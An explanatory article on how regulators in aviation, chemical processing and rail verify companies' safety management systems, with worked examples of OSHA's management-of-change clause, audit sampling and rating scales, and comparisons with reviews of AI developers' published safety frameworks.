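# How regulators verify companies' safety management systems and published safety frameworks

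## What is a safety management system, and what does verifying one mean?

A safety management system is the organised set of policies, risk assessments, procedures, checks and responsibilities that a company uses to control its safety risks. Airlines, railways, chemical plants and offshore oil operators run such systems, often because the law requires it. The law usually specifies what the system must contain and lets the company design it. To check compliance, a regulator must therefore assess how the company works as well as its equipment. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to publish documents with a similar purpose, called safety frameworks, and outsiders checking whether a developer follows its framework face much the same task.

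### The four components

Aviation has the most settled description of a safety management system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, divides it into four components: safety policy and objectives, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. National regulators have written the same division into their own rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the division in *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024) using a fictional operator, Flyslow Aviation, whose technicians sometimes get out-of-calibration tools from the tool room.

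In the safety policy, management sets objectives and states who is accountable for what. Flyslow's managers, for example, review their performance figures and past audits and set a target of issuing 20 per cent fewer uncalibrated tools over the coming year. The policy must also name an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff needed to run them.

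Safety risk management means identifying what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it. For example, an employee reports that the tool room has issued an uncalibrated tool. The manager who runs the room maps how tools go in and out, looks for points where mistakes could happen, and rates the risk as moderate. Under the US rules, risk combines how severe a hazard's effect could be with how likely that effect is, and a common way to rate it is a grid of severity against likelihood. Managers and employees then agree on controls: a full check of the tool-tracking software, a review of expiry dates at the start of every shift, signs in the tool room, and talking points for staff meetings. Before introducing these controls, they have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the new procedure creates hazards of its own.

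The FAA's example contains a mistake. The agency repeatedly tells operators to rate the likelihood of an accident or incident, not of the hazard that might lead to one. But the fictional manager in its example rates how likely the room is to issue an uncalibrated tool, which is the hazard. A checker who looked only for a completed grid would miss this mistake.

Safety assurance means checking afterwards that the controls are being used and that they work. The company monitors daily work, audits itself, investigates incidents, and lets employees report hazards confidentially and without fear of reprisal. In the tool room, it might count how many tools still go out past their calibration date each month. If the count is high because staff are skipping the start-of-shift review, the company needs to retrain them or give them time to do it. If staff do the review every morning and expired tools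 still reach the technicians, the control itself is at fault, and the company goes back to risk management to redesign it.

Safety promotion is training and communication, such as showing a new technician where to find the calibration date on a wrench or telling the shift what came of last month's report.

A safety management system doesn't have to be elaborate. The FAA accepts a notebook or a spreadsheet as a record, and it exempts businesses with a single pilot from several duties, including the confidential reporting channel. It wants each operator to build a system that fits its own work, so two operators can comply with the same section of the rules with almost no procedures in common. This makes inspecting them harder.

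### Why regulators write rules of this kind

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines when it is a bad idea for a regulator to simply tell companies what to do. It sorts rules by the stage of a company's activity at which they intervene. In a meat plant, a technology-based rule prescribes a control, such as a particular kind of refrigeration. A performance-based rule sets a target for a measured result, such as a maximum level of Salmonella in samples. A management-based rule requires the plant to plan how it will control contamination. The plant must work out where contamination could arise, choose the points in production where staff can stop it, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. The US Department of Agriculture issued management-based rules for meat and poultry in 1996 and combined them with performance standards for E. coli and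 Salmonella.

The FAA calls its rule on safety management "performance-based" because the rule describes an end state and leaves the means open. But in Coglianese and Lazer's terms the rule is management-based, because it requires operators to have a set of processes and does not specify an accident rate.

Prescribing a control works well where firms are similar and their technology changes little, because the same control suits them all. Where the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a required result instead and let each firm find its own least expensive way to meet it. Regulation is harder where firms differ and results are hard to measure. Meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which cannot detect microbes. Laboratory tests can, but the meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. For chemical plants there is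 no test of safe handling, and accidents are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of safety. The National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) describes much the same conditions offshore, where no two facilities are alike and even a single platform changes as its crews rotate.

In such industries the company also tends to know much more than the regulator about its own hazards and what it would take to reduce them. The core argument for management-based regulation is that a duty to plan leaves the decision to the party with this knowledge. Its obvious weakness is that a company that knows how to reduce a risk may still prefer not to pay for it.

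Coglianese and Lazer treat planning as a two-step decision. A company first decides whether to plan. Planning has a cost, C, and the company expects a payoff, E(M), from carrying out the plan. After planning, it learns the true payoff, M, and decides whether to carry out the plan. The model produces four cases.

- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the company plans and acts without any law.
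- If E(M) is less than C but M would be positive, the regulator need only force the company to plan, and self-interest does the rest.
- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the company plans willingly and then stops, so the regulator has to enforce the carrying out.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the regulator has to enforce both.

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is based on the assumption that the second case is common. Firms must write a plan for using less of them but need not follow it. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, though "at least some" is a low bar and the firms were reporting on themselves. Coglianese and Lazer think the last case, where neither planning nor acting benefits the company, is probably the most common. It is also the most demanding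 for the regulator. Companies will write plans that are cheap to carry out if officials can check only whether they follow them, and won't carry out costly plans if officials can check only the planning. Penalties help in proportion to the chance that somebody notices the failure, so the approach depends on verification. Coglianese and Lazer concede that what officials have to verify is somewhat open-ended, because good management differs from one company to the next.

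### What a verifier can ask

A verifier who has to judge both the plan and the practice can ask four questions about a safety management system: does it exist on paper, do people follow it, does it work, and would it be enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level if everybody followed it? Each question is harder to answer than the one before and needs a different kind of evidence.

Regulators gather most of that evidence through inspections and audits. An inspection checks particular equipment, records or activities against requirements. Railway inspections cover track, signals, bridges and crossings, among other things, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* (2021). An audit is a planned examination of whether the management system meets stated criteria, based on documents, interviews and observed practice. For example, an inspector can establish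 that a valve is in place and opens, while an auditor examines whether the company would have noticed by itself if the valve were missing.

Inspection establishes plain facts, but its coverage is limited. Some visits to offshore platforms last only a few hours because the flight is long and the weather has to hold, and on a large installation inspectors can test only a small fraction of what might be wrong. The National Academies also worry that an operator expecting inspectors to look at its safety valves will maintain them but may spend too little on training and working procedures, which no one can check by looking at hardware.

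For the management system itself, aviation regulators have turned a version of the four questions into a marking scheme. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), whose core members in 2019 were 18 aviation authorities, sets it out in the SM ICG's *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019). Assessors go through the system feature by feature and decide which of these levels each has reached:

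- Present: the company has documented it.
- Suitable: it fits the size, nature and complexity of the organisation and the risk in its activity.
- Operating: people use it, and it produces an output.
- Effective: it achieves the desired outcome and has a positive effect on safety.

Britain's regulator, the CAA, applies the same levels in its *Assessment of a Safety Management System*. Papua New Guinea's regulator, CASA PNG, issued its own version, the *SMS Evaluation Tool*, in July 2026.

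Under the SM ICG definitions, a company must document a practice before it can count as Operating or Effective, so a workshop with excellent habits but no written procedure gets no credit for them. The group reasons that documentation makes results consistent and repeatable. That is reasonable, but a manual is also the easiest thing for a company to produce. Roberts (2013), writing with the same group in *New Role for the Regulator*, warns that a well-crafted manual and a training course do not by themselves make a system effective.

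The scheme also limits what an inspector can do when people follow a system that does not achieve its purpose. A finding is an auditor's recorded conclusion that a company does not meet a criterion, together with the evidence for it. Before a regulator grants a certificate, SM ICG expects every process to be Present and Suitable. Once the system is running, the inspector should record a finding for a process that is not Operating, but may at most record an observation, with suggestions for improvement, for one that is Operating but not Effective. This is probably because effectiveness is a matter of judgement, and SM ICG cautions that inspectors' judgements may be subjective.

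Checking whether a system is "suitable" comes closest to checking whether it would be enough, but it is a weaker test. An assessor can often decide from a desk whether a process suits a company of a given size and type. That does not settle whether the public should bear the remaining risk. To start on that question, Roberts suggests comparing the biggest risks on the company's own register with the risks the state has identified and those on similar companies' registers. If the company's register omits a major risk, following the rest of the system faithfully will not control it.

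*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of review, which correspond to different parts of the ladder. A compliance review assesses whether a company follows its framework or the rules. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, if followed, would control the risk well enough. A company can pass either review and fail the other, because its staff may follow a weak plan exactly or ignore a good one.

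It isn't clear which of the two reviews, adequacy or compliance, should cover whether the system works. A compliance reviewer at Flyslow could confirm that staff check the dates at the start of every shift and still not know how many expired tools go out. Homewood and colleagues define adequacy broadly enough to include how a company implements its framework, so evidence about results belongs in the adequacy review, but a reviewer who has only the document cannot provide that evidence.

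In some industries, a company must produce a safety case, which is a written argument that its operation is safe enough. In it, the company tries to persuade a sceptical reader that its management system, meaning what it does to control its risks, is adequate. The regulator's job is to look for weak steps in the argument.

AI safety frameworks are the same general kind of document as the plans and manuals of these older industries. In a framework, a developer states how it will assess and control severe risks from its most capable models, for instance help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. Homewood and colleagues put the number of companies with a published framework at 12 in May 2025, and lawmakers have begun to make such documents binding. As with an airline, insiders know far more than outsiders about whether practice matches the text. The main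 difference is who writes the standard. Flyslow chooses its own target for the tool room and its own grid for rating risk, but federal rules list the processes it must have, and it must still follow older rules on aircraft, crews and maintenance. A reviewer who measures an AI developer against its framework is using a standard the developer wrote. The developer can even use the framework to set how much risk is acceptable, and some companies define that partly by reference to what their competitors have released. A developer that promised little can therefore pass a compliance review easily, and an adequacy review would be needed to show that its commitments were weak.

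## How is a duty to manage safety turned into requirements an inspector can check?

The US rule on chemical plants has the stated purpose of "preventing or minimizing the consequences of catastrophic releases". An inspector cannot check that directly, so regulators break the duty down until they reach statements that a dated record, a look at the equipment or a conversation with an operator can show to be true or false. For a change to a plant's equipment, the breakdown might run like this:

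- Duty: the company must prevent catastrophic releases or limit the harm they do.
- Required process: the company must review changes before making them, because a modification can defeat a safeguard that worked until then.
- Audit criterion: the company assessed the effect of this particular change on safety before making it.
- Acceptable evidence: an assessment with a signature and a date, a log of when the equipment started, and the accounts of the people who ran it.
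- Finding: the company started the equipment on 3 March and wrote the assessment on 10 March.

Turning the duty to manage safety into requirements an inspector can check loses part of the duty. For example, a thoughtless assessment with the right date on it meets the requirement but does very little to fulfil the duty.

### The management-of-change clause, worked through

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) is a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States. The rule took effect in 1992 and covers processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions.

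Management of change is one of the rule's 14 elements. The employer must "establish and implement written procedures to manage changes" to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Under these procedures, staff must address five matters before any change: its technical basis, its impact on safety and health, any modification to operating procedures, the time period it needs, and who has to authorise it. Before start-up, the employer must inform and train the people whose work the change affects. The employer must also update any plant safety information or operating procedures that the change makes out of date. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", one that "satisfies the design specification".

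Take an invented plant that handles enough ammonia to fall under the rule. A feed pump fails. The design specification calls for a maximum discharge pressure of 15 bar, but the only spare in the storeroom can reach 20 bar, and the maintenance crew fits it the same afternoon. An inspector who arrives that summer could apply these criteria:

| Part of the clause | Criterion | Records | Interviews and observation |
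|---|---|---|---|
| (l)(1), scope | The plant treated the new pump as a change, unless the pump satisfied the design specification | Design specification, data sheet for the new pump, work order | Read the plate on the installed pump; ask the crew how they decide what counts as a change |
| (l)(1), procedure | The plant has a written procedure for changes and used it for this pump | The procedure and the completed change form | Ask the crew to describe the steps they took |
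| (l)(2) | Before the pump started, staff had addressed all five matters | Dated change form, pressure calculations for the pipework and relief valve, control-room log | Ask the engineer who signed the form what they checked |
| (l)(3) | Affected employees and contractors knew of the change and had training in it before start-up | Training record with names and dates | Ask operators on each shift what changed and what they now do differently |
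| (l)(4) | The plant's safety information describes the new pump | Equipment file, piping diagram, design basis of the relief valve | Compare the diagram with the equipment |
| (l)(5) | The operating procedure gives the right limits | The copy in use and its revision date | Ask an operator to find the pressure limit |

For three decades, OSHA's inspectors had an official checklist of this kind in *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994), the agency's instructions for enforcing the rule. For this clause, it lists nine questions on records, one on site conditions and two for interviews. The inspector answers each with a yes or a no, and any "No" normally leads to a citation, the formal notice of a violation. The instructions also classify almost every violation of the rule as serious because the rule's requirements depend on one another.

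Most of the questions closely copy the clause. They establish whether a plant's procedures cover the impact on safety, but not whether anyone assessed that impact well. In a separate step of the instructions, inspectors compare the quality of a company's procedures with acceptable industry practice. For this step, the instructions cite detailed standards on matters such as alarms for emergency planning, but only the clause itself for management of change.

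OSHA removed the checklist in January 2024, as the National Law Review's *OSHA Updates Its Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Instruction* (2024) reports. Its replacement, OSHA's *Process Safety Management (PSM) of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (2024), answers questions about enforcement policy, some with a scenario for context. The clause did not change, so the criteria in the table still follow from it.

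At the invented plant, the inspector might write:

> The employer breached 29 CFR 1910.119(l)(1). On 3 March 2026 it replaced ammonia feed pump P-12, which had a specified maximum discharge pressure of 15 bar, with a pump that can reach 20 bar. The new pump did not satisfy the design specification, so it was not a replacement in kind. The employer did not implement its written procedure MC-04, which requires a signed safety assessment before start-up. The control-room log records start-up at 16:20 on 3 March, but the assessment is dated 10 March. Between those dates, the employer had no calculation to show that the relief valve could protect the line, which left nearby employees at risk from an ammonia release.

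The facts come from the employer's own documents, so the finding doesn't depend on the inspector's opinion of how dangerous the pump was. It also addresses the most likely defence, that the crew only swapped one pump for another. The finding cites (l)(1) because the written procedure was sound but the crew ignored it. If the procedure had allowed assessments after a change, the employer would have breached (l)(2) instead. If nobody had told the operators about the higher pressure, the inspector could make a separate finding under (l)(3), with its own evidence.

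An inspector's finding cites the rule, never the checklist. OSHA's letters and memoranda explain the rule but "cannot create additional employer obligations", according to the opening notice of *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016), a memorandum to OSHA's regional offices on engineering standards.

A finding that "management of change is inadequate" would start an argument about what "adequate" means. To try to prevent this, Ireland's rail regulator has a second auditor review every audit outcome before the company sees it. *A Review of an National Safety Authority's Supervision Activities & Audit Outcomes*, by O'Duffy, Kim and Popplestone, explains that the reviewer checks that each outcome is specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and timely.

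The clause covers some changes less clearly than a change to a pump. A plant that halves its night shift may respond to a leak more slowly, but the clause lists chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, not staffing. OSHA had to issue separate guidance on staffing changes, *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009). An inspector would have the strongest case by linking the staffing cut to something the clause does list, such as an emergency procedure that assumes two operators.

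### How the US, Canada and Britain specify the duty

Some elements of the US rule set deadlines, while others depend on judgement. The employer must start investigating a serious incident within 48 hours, repeat operators' training at least every three years and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five. For the hazard analysis itself, however, the employer may use any of six named methods or "an appropriate equivalent methodology", provided the choice suits the process. OSHA's 1994 instructions partly reflect this difference. They allow inspectors without specialist training to assess hot work permits or incident investigations, but reserve hazard analysis and management of change for more detailed investigation.

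The latest amendment listed in the rule's text dates from 2013. A revision has been under consideration, but OSHA moved it to its "long-term actions" in September 2025. The law firm Orr & Reno reports that it is still there on the 2026 agenda, which means OSHA expects to take no new step within 12 months. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to realign its related rule on chemical accidents with OSHA's. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls the proposal a shift towards deregulation.

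Canada rewrote its railway rules in 2015 with enforcement in mind. Transport Canada, the regulator, set out the design in correspondence with the country's accident investigators, which they published in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-05*. The regulations centre on 12 processes, and Transport Canada describes them as a deliberate hybrid of three kinds of requirement:

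- Prescriptive: a company must have a certain number of the processes, depending on the extent of its operations, and some of them must contain a procedure, method or plan.
- Management-based: the company decides what each procedure or plan looks like, as long as it achieves what the regulations ask for.
- Performance-based: the company must regularly assess whether its system works, through an annual monitoring report and internal audits, and correct what it finds.

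Like the FAA's rule, these regulations are less performance-based than their label suggests, and the prescriptive part has done more to help inspectors. The regulations specify when a railway must carry out a risk assessment and what the assessment must contain, and they require the railway to act on the risks and evaluate whether the action worked. The railway must also notify the minister when it begins to carry a different dangerous good, or when a proposed change to operations may affect the safety of the public or staff. The second condition is broad enough to include a cut in staffing, which the US clause doesn't mention, but it leaves room for dispute over what "may affect" safety.

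The 2015 regulations are under review. In January 2026, Transport Canada said it wanted to add principles of effectiveness to the regulatory framework and would continue consulting outside parties through the year.

British law relies more on a written argument from the company. Operators of upper-tier sites, those with the greatest potential for a major accident, must submit a safety report and keep it up to date. The authorities assess these reports against criteria published in a Safety Report Assessment Manual. According to Cogent Skills' *Regulatory inspection*, specialist inspectors then visit the site with the manual's requirements, the relevant parts of the report and notes from earlier visits. They can therefore check the company against its own claims. Cogent Skills, a training body that sells help with inspections, advises managers to go through the criteria beforehand and fix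 any gaps. Managers can do this because the criteria are published, but publication also lets a consultant write a report to suit the assessor.

European rail law divides the duty even more finely, into criteria lettered A to W and split into 87 clauses, six of them on risk management. O'Duffy and colleagues still needed judgement and experience to sort 505 outcomes of Irish audits from 2012 to 2019 under those clauses.

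### How outside standards and company procedures become enforceable

No legislator could specify the right wall thickness for every pipe or the right test interval for every valve, so the US rule requires equipment to meet "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). The employer must have documents showing that its equipment does so, and inspections and tests must follow such practices too.

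Employers choose which practices to apply. Galassi lists four sources, without ranking them: codes that governments have widely adopted, such as those for fire and electrical safety; consensus standards from engineering bodies; other industry documents, such as the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets; and a company's internal standards. For example, OSHA will accept either the American Petroleum Institute's document or an international standard for installing relief valves in a refinery, although their requirements are not identical.

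Once the employer has chosen a standard, OSHA's treatment of any departure from it depends on whether the committee of engineers that wrote it used "shall" or "should". If the standard uses "shall" and the employer does something else, OSHA presumes a violation, and the employer gets a chance to explain why its own approach is also good practice. If the standard uses "should", OSHA presumes that following the advice is acceptable but does not presume a violation when the employer departs from it, so the inspector has to evaluate the alternative.

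Employers' freedom to choose which standards to follow has limits. A refinery that relies on a practice written for ammonia refrigeration may control its hazards badly and be cited. Picking provisions from several standards can also leave gaps, because the writers of each standard design it as a package. Galassi notes that inspectors have sometimes made a similar mistake, citing ammonia refrigeration systems under petroleum standards for relief valves. A new edition of a standard doesn't oblige a plant to rebuild unless it is explicitly retroactive, but the employer must still show that its older equipment is safe.

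A company's own procedures can bind it even when they go beyond industry practice. Suppose a published standard allows five years between tests of a vessel, the company's written procedure allows only two, and the plant tests after four. The plant has met the published standard, but under Galassi's guidance an inspector may still consider a citation, because another clause requires the employer to implement its written maintenance procedures. Ireland's rail regulator does this more directly, by defining a non-compliance to include any breach of the company's internal standards.

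Law firms that advise employers dislike this. Foley & Lardner calls it "circular logic" that a company can rely on an internal procedure as good practice while OSHA still judges, case by case, whether it is. The logic isn't really circular, because the test is what engineers outside the company generally accept, but the employer does have to justify its procedure. A more serious objection is that companies have an incentive to promise less. If two companies both test after four years, the one that promised a test every two years risks a citation, while the one that promised a test every five years does not.

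### What happens when a company writes weak procedures

A company may be tempted to respond by promising less, as may an AI developer that drafts its own safety framework. The US rule leaves little room for this with equipment, because a company's internal standard must itself be good practice. A company that writes a lax standard has therefore broken the rule even if it follows that standard. But recognised good practice, as the rule uses the term, covers how equipment is designed, maintained, inspected and tested, not how well a company manages change or investigates incidents. For those activities, the minimum requirements are mostly the contents that the rule lists.

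How well that minimum requirement works depends on how a company tries to avoid it. Suppose the ammonia plant's procedure exempts any change costing less than $50,000. An inspector can record a finding at once, because the rule exempts only replacements in kind, regardless of cost.

Suppose instead that the form has a box for the impact on safety and the engineer has written "none". The engineer has arguably addressed the matter, so the inspector needs a fact that contradicts the entry. The rule also requires the plant to record its safe upper and lower limits for things like pressure. If the recorded upper limit is 16 bar and the new pump can reach 20, the inspector can use the company's own record to show that "none" is wrong.

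A company could be subtler and loosen its design specification to "a pump suitable for ammonia". Nearly every replacement would then be in kind, and the change procedure would seldom apply. But the loose specification would make it harder to comply with other clauses, which require the company to document the design basis of its relief system and the codes it used. An inspector who reads only the section on change would miss this problem. In its 1994 instructions, OSHA tells inspectors to follow a change from one element into the others and look at a sample of the related records.

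A procedure can pass all these checks and still be poor. The US rule leaves adequacy mainly to the company, which must verify at least every three years that its procedures "are adequate and are being followed". The rule does not define "adequate". In Canada, the minister of transport can order a railway to correct deficiencies in its safety management system that could put safety at risk, according to Transport Canada. The minister doesn't need proof that the railway has broken its own procedures, so a railway gets less protection from writing undemanding ones.

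### Marking on a scale

Aviation authorities can also record partial success by rating a process as Present, Suitable, Operating or Effective. The same process could receive any of these ratings. Suppose Flyslow Aviation, the fictional operator with the tool-room problem, plans to replace its tool-tracking software, and the assessor is rating how it manages change.

- Present: the safety manual has a chapter on managing change, copied from a large airline. It requires approval from a board of six department heads, and Flyslow has three managers. The chapter exists and cannot work there.
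- Suitable: the managers have cut the chapter down to a two-page form, which the tool-room manager fills in and the accountable executive signs. It fits the company, but nobody has used it yet.
- Operating: the manager completes the form before the software goes live and notes that calibration dates could get lost in the transfer. The shift gets its training. Nobody compares the old and new records afterwards, and expired tools reach the technicians for a month.
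- Effective: because of the same warning, the manager runs both systems side by side, finds 14 missing dates and restores them before any expired tool goes out. Records of other recent changes show the same pattern of problems foreseen and dealt with.

If a checklist covered only whether staff assessed the change beforehand, the last two cases would get the same mark. They get different ratings on the scale, but to rate the process as Effective, the assessor must believe that it produced the good result, and one smooth software change would be weak evidence of that.

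SM ICG's *Safety Management System Inspector Competency Guidance and Training Programme Outline* (2024) describes a similar shift for aviation inspectors, from strictly checking compliance to evaluating how well the system performs. It calls for inspectors to judge whether a company's risk assessments are appropriate, including those for changes. Inspectors can record these judgements on the scale. But a process that falls short only of Effective normally earns no finding, so the law gives the least support to the level that matters most for safety.

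### Precise criteria and loose ones

Transport Canada has tried both prescriptive rules and assessments of effectiveness. In 2014, it expected the new railway regulations to make enforcement easier because they were more prescriptive than the old ones. In April 2022, it began assessing the effectiveness of a railway's safety management system in every audit, defining effectiveness as the degree to which the processes "produce the desired result". It wrote indicators for these assessments and revised them in 2024.

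The railways have complained about both approaches in replies that the Transportation Safety Board of Canada published. Their association says that audits still dwell on administrative issues instead of staying focused on safety, and that the industry lacks clarity about the deficiencies in effectiveness that accident investigators keep reporting. It also objected that the regulator had developed its first indicators without the railways' input. The association has an interest in lighter oversight, but precise criteria do draw attention to paperwork, and loose ones do leave a company unsure what would satisfy the next inspector. Transport Canada is now working on a method that would place effectiveness on a spectrum, and in March 2026 the Board rated the department's progress as unsatisfactory.

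In the ammonia pump example, a regulator could require only that the assessment be dated before start-up. Any inspector could enforce that criterion, but a dated and otherwise empty form would satisfy it. If the regulator instead requires the assessment to be adequate, an empty form fails, but the verdict depends on the inspector's engineering knowledge, and the company can hire an engineer who disagrees. The treatment of "shall" and "should" in US enforcement is one way to handle this problem. A precise requirement creates a presumption that the company may argue against.

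A precise criterion can also be hard to meet without thinking. For example, it could require the assessment to state the highest pressure the new pump can produce and compare it with the limit for each component downstream. A false figure would then be easy to expose, and an accurate one would reveal the problem with the relief valve. But this criterion works only for pumps. A new chemical, a software update and a smaller night shift would each need a different one, and under a management-based rule the company usually has to write it.

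## What does an inspector do during an audit?

An inspector with a list of criteria still has to choose a plant, a part of that plant and a few records out of thousands. OSHA has published most of its instructions for making these choices as part of two campaigns, its national emphasis programmes for refineries and for chemical plants. The refinery programme began in June 2007, two years after an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and ended in 2011. The chemical programme began as a pilot in 2009 and expanded to include refineries in 2017. OSHA calls the visits inspections, but they are largely audits of the management system.

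### Choosing the plant

Until 2007, most OSHA inspections followed an accident, complaint or referral. Marshall (2012), then the agency's coordinator for process safety, puts the share at 73 per cent in his talk *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*. In the refinery programme, almost all the visits were planned.

Under OSHA's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017), headquarters builds a list of plants to inspect from companies' filings with the Environmental Protection Agency, the industry codes of explosives makers, earlier citations and local offices' knowledge. Regional staff mark for deletion any plant that has closed or that was inspected under the programme in the past three years. Headquarters then puts the list in random order, and local offices work down it, with some freedom to reorder visits within a small batch. Inspectors therefore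 can't keep returning to the plants they know, and a clean record doesn't exempt a company from a visit.

The list also leaves out employers that OSHA has approved for its Voluntary Protection Programs. Inspectors visit these employers' plants under the emphasis programme only after an accident, a complaint or a referral.

### The opening meeting and the first walk

At the opening meeting, the inspector checks whether the rule applies by asking for a list of the chemicals on site and the largest quantity of each. If nothing on the list reaches the legal threshold and no other ground for coverage applies, the inspection ends there. Otherwise, the inspector asks someone who can explain the company's safety management to describe the worst releases that could happen and the controls that would prevent them. From this description, the inspector learns how the plant works and gets a set of claims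 to test.

The team then walks round the plant to check whether it matches what the managers have just described. Inspectors note corroded or leaking equipment, vents that discharge into the open air, and where the company has put its control rooms and trailers. The explosion at Texas City was much deadlier because trailers near the unit were full of people who didn't need to be there. The team also asks workers, their representatives and contractors what they think is wrong. Inspectors wear flame-retardant clothing, and to use an ordinary camera they need a permit and a gas meter running beside it, because the camera's electronics could ignite a vapour.

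After the walk, the team leader chooses one or more units to examine closely. To rank the units, the leader considers each one's age, chemicals and incident reports, the number of people nearby and the operators' opinions. The leader should normally pick a unit that earlier visits missed, but may return to one that is more dangerous. OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2009) warns team leaders not to rely too heavily on this ranking, because one of the most recent major US refinery disasters at the time happened in a unit thought to be among the safer ones.

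### Asking for documents

Inspectors usually ask for a list first, then choose which records to read. A refinery might have hundreds of relief valves, which open to let fluid out when the pressure gets too high. Under the 2009 instructions, the company had to list every relief device in the chosen unit, along with how often it was inspected, the dates of its last two inspections and the date of the next. The inspectors then selected five devices and asked for the design records of each. To check training, they took a list of everyone who operated the unit, picked four hourly workers and one supervisor at random, and read their training records.

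Asking for lists first spares the company from copying thousands of pages. It also leaves the choice of files with the inspector.

To choose which pressure vessels to check, the inspectors picked one at random from the three oldest in the unit, one from the three that ran at the highest pressure, one from the three that ran hottest, and so on. Choosing from these higher-risk groups makes inspectors more likely to find a thin or cracked wall, but they can't use the results to estimate what share of all the plant's vessels are defective.

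### Why OSHA withheld some of its questions

OSHA inspectors originally looked at the whole management system and followed whatever they found. These inspections took so much time that the agency carried out very few of them. The refinery programme replaced this open-ended method with two lists of specific questions, which inspectors answered with yes, no or not applicable.

OSHA published the first list and kept it fixed throughout the programme. It drew the second from a larger bank of questions and changed it every two to four weeks. Inspectors could see each new version about a week before it took effect, and used the one in force on the day of the opening meeting. If a question on the second list didn't apply to the chosen unit, they had to replace it with the next one on a numbered reserve list, so they couldn't swap a hard question for an easy one.

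OSHA expected the new method to produce more inspections than the open-ended one, but perhaps fewer violations. It kept the changing questions secret "for inspection integrity purposes". The instructions give no further reason for the secrecy, but a company that knew which 15 questions inspectors would ask could get those 15 things right and neglect the rest. When the questions are secret, they serve as a sample of everything the rule requires, so the company's best preparation is to comply with the whole rule.

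The chemical programme dropped the fixed list and kept only the secret questions, with different sets for ammonia refrigeration, storage and chemical processing. OSHA had still not released the questions when it removed the checklist from its general enforcement instructions, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't judge whether they are any good. But the secrecy isn't unfair to companies in the way a secret law would be, since every question has to be based on a published requirement.

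### Tracing one hazard through the plant

OSHA had found that refineries and large chemical plants typically had extensive written programmes but did not carry them out well, so it told inspectors to concentrate on whether employers followed their own programmes. Inspectors learn the most about this by tracing one hazard from the risk assessment to the equipment and the people who work with it.

Suppose that a vessel in an invented refinery has a relief valve on top, with an isolation valve below it so that maintenance crews can take the relief valve away for testing. If somebody leaves the isolation valve closed, the relief valve can't protect the vessel. Several questions on OSHA's published list deal with exactly this arrangement, and an inspector could work through them in this order:

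1. **Risk assessment.** The refinery's hazard analysis recognises that somebody could leave the isolation valve closed. As a safeguard, it calls for a car seal, a cable or tie that holds the handle in the open position until somebody cuts it.
2. **Design records.** The file gives the vessel's maximum pressure and the pressure at which the relief valve opens. Marshall describes a plant where the relief device would have opened at 540 pounds per square inch on equipment with a limit of 480.
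3. **Equipment.** The inspector goes to the vessel and checks that the isolation valve is open and has a seal on it.
4. **Operating procedure.** A written procedure says who may cut a seal and who must replace it.
5. **Maintenance records.** The company has tested the relief valve as often as its own schedule requires. If the last test found the valve heavily fouled, the company has shortened the interval.
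6. **The company's own audit.** Within the past three years, the company has checked that staff follow the seal procedure.

At the invented refinery, the first two steps go well, but the third does not because the isolation valve is open but has no seal. The inspector then interviews people to find out whether the missing seal is a single lapse or a regular problem. The safety manager says that supervisors check the seals every month. The supervisor produces a log with a tick for every month, including the current one. A night-shift operator says that the crew cut the seal for maintenance in the spring and that the spare seals are in an office that is locked at night. A contractor who removes relief valves for testing has never heard of the procedure.

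The accounts in this example can differ without anyone lying. The manager knows the procedure, the supervisor may have ticked the log from memory, and the operator and the contractor know what happens at the valve. An inspector who had spoken only to the manager would have recorded that the check was done monthly. Under the 2009 instructions, inspectors similarly had to compare a refinery's list of production increases with what process engineers and lead operators told them, to see whether the company had reviewed each increase beforehand.

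Missing seals are a common failing. Marshall gives examples of citations for uncontrolled or unsealed isolation valves under three parts of the rule: as a departure from engineering standards, as defective equipment, and as a failure to act on a hazard analysis that had recommended a seal.

### How many records are enough?

An inspector can walk to one valve, but can't read every record in a refinery. How much a sample can show depends on its size and on how common the defects are. Let p be the share of records that are defective, and n the number the inspector draws at random. If the plant has a large number of records, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one defect is:

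1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of records are defective, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one defective record. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires a sample of 59.

| Records drawn | Chance of finding a defect if 1% are defective | If 5% are defective | If 30% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 83% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | over 99% |
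| 59 | 45% | 95% | over 99% |

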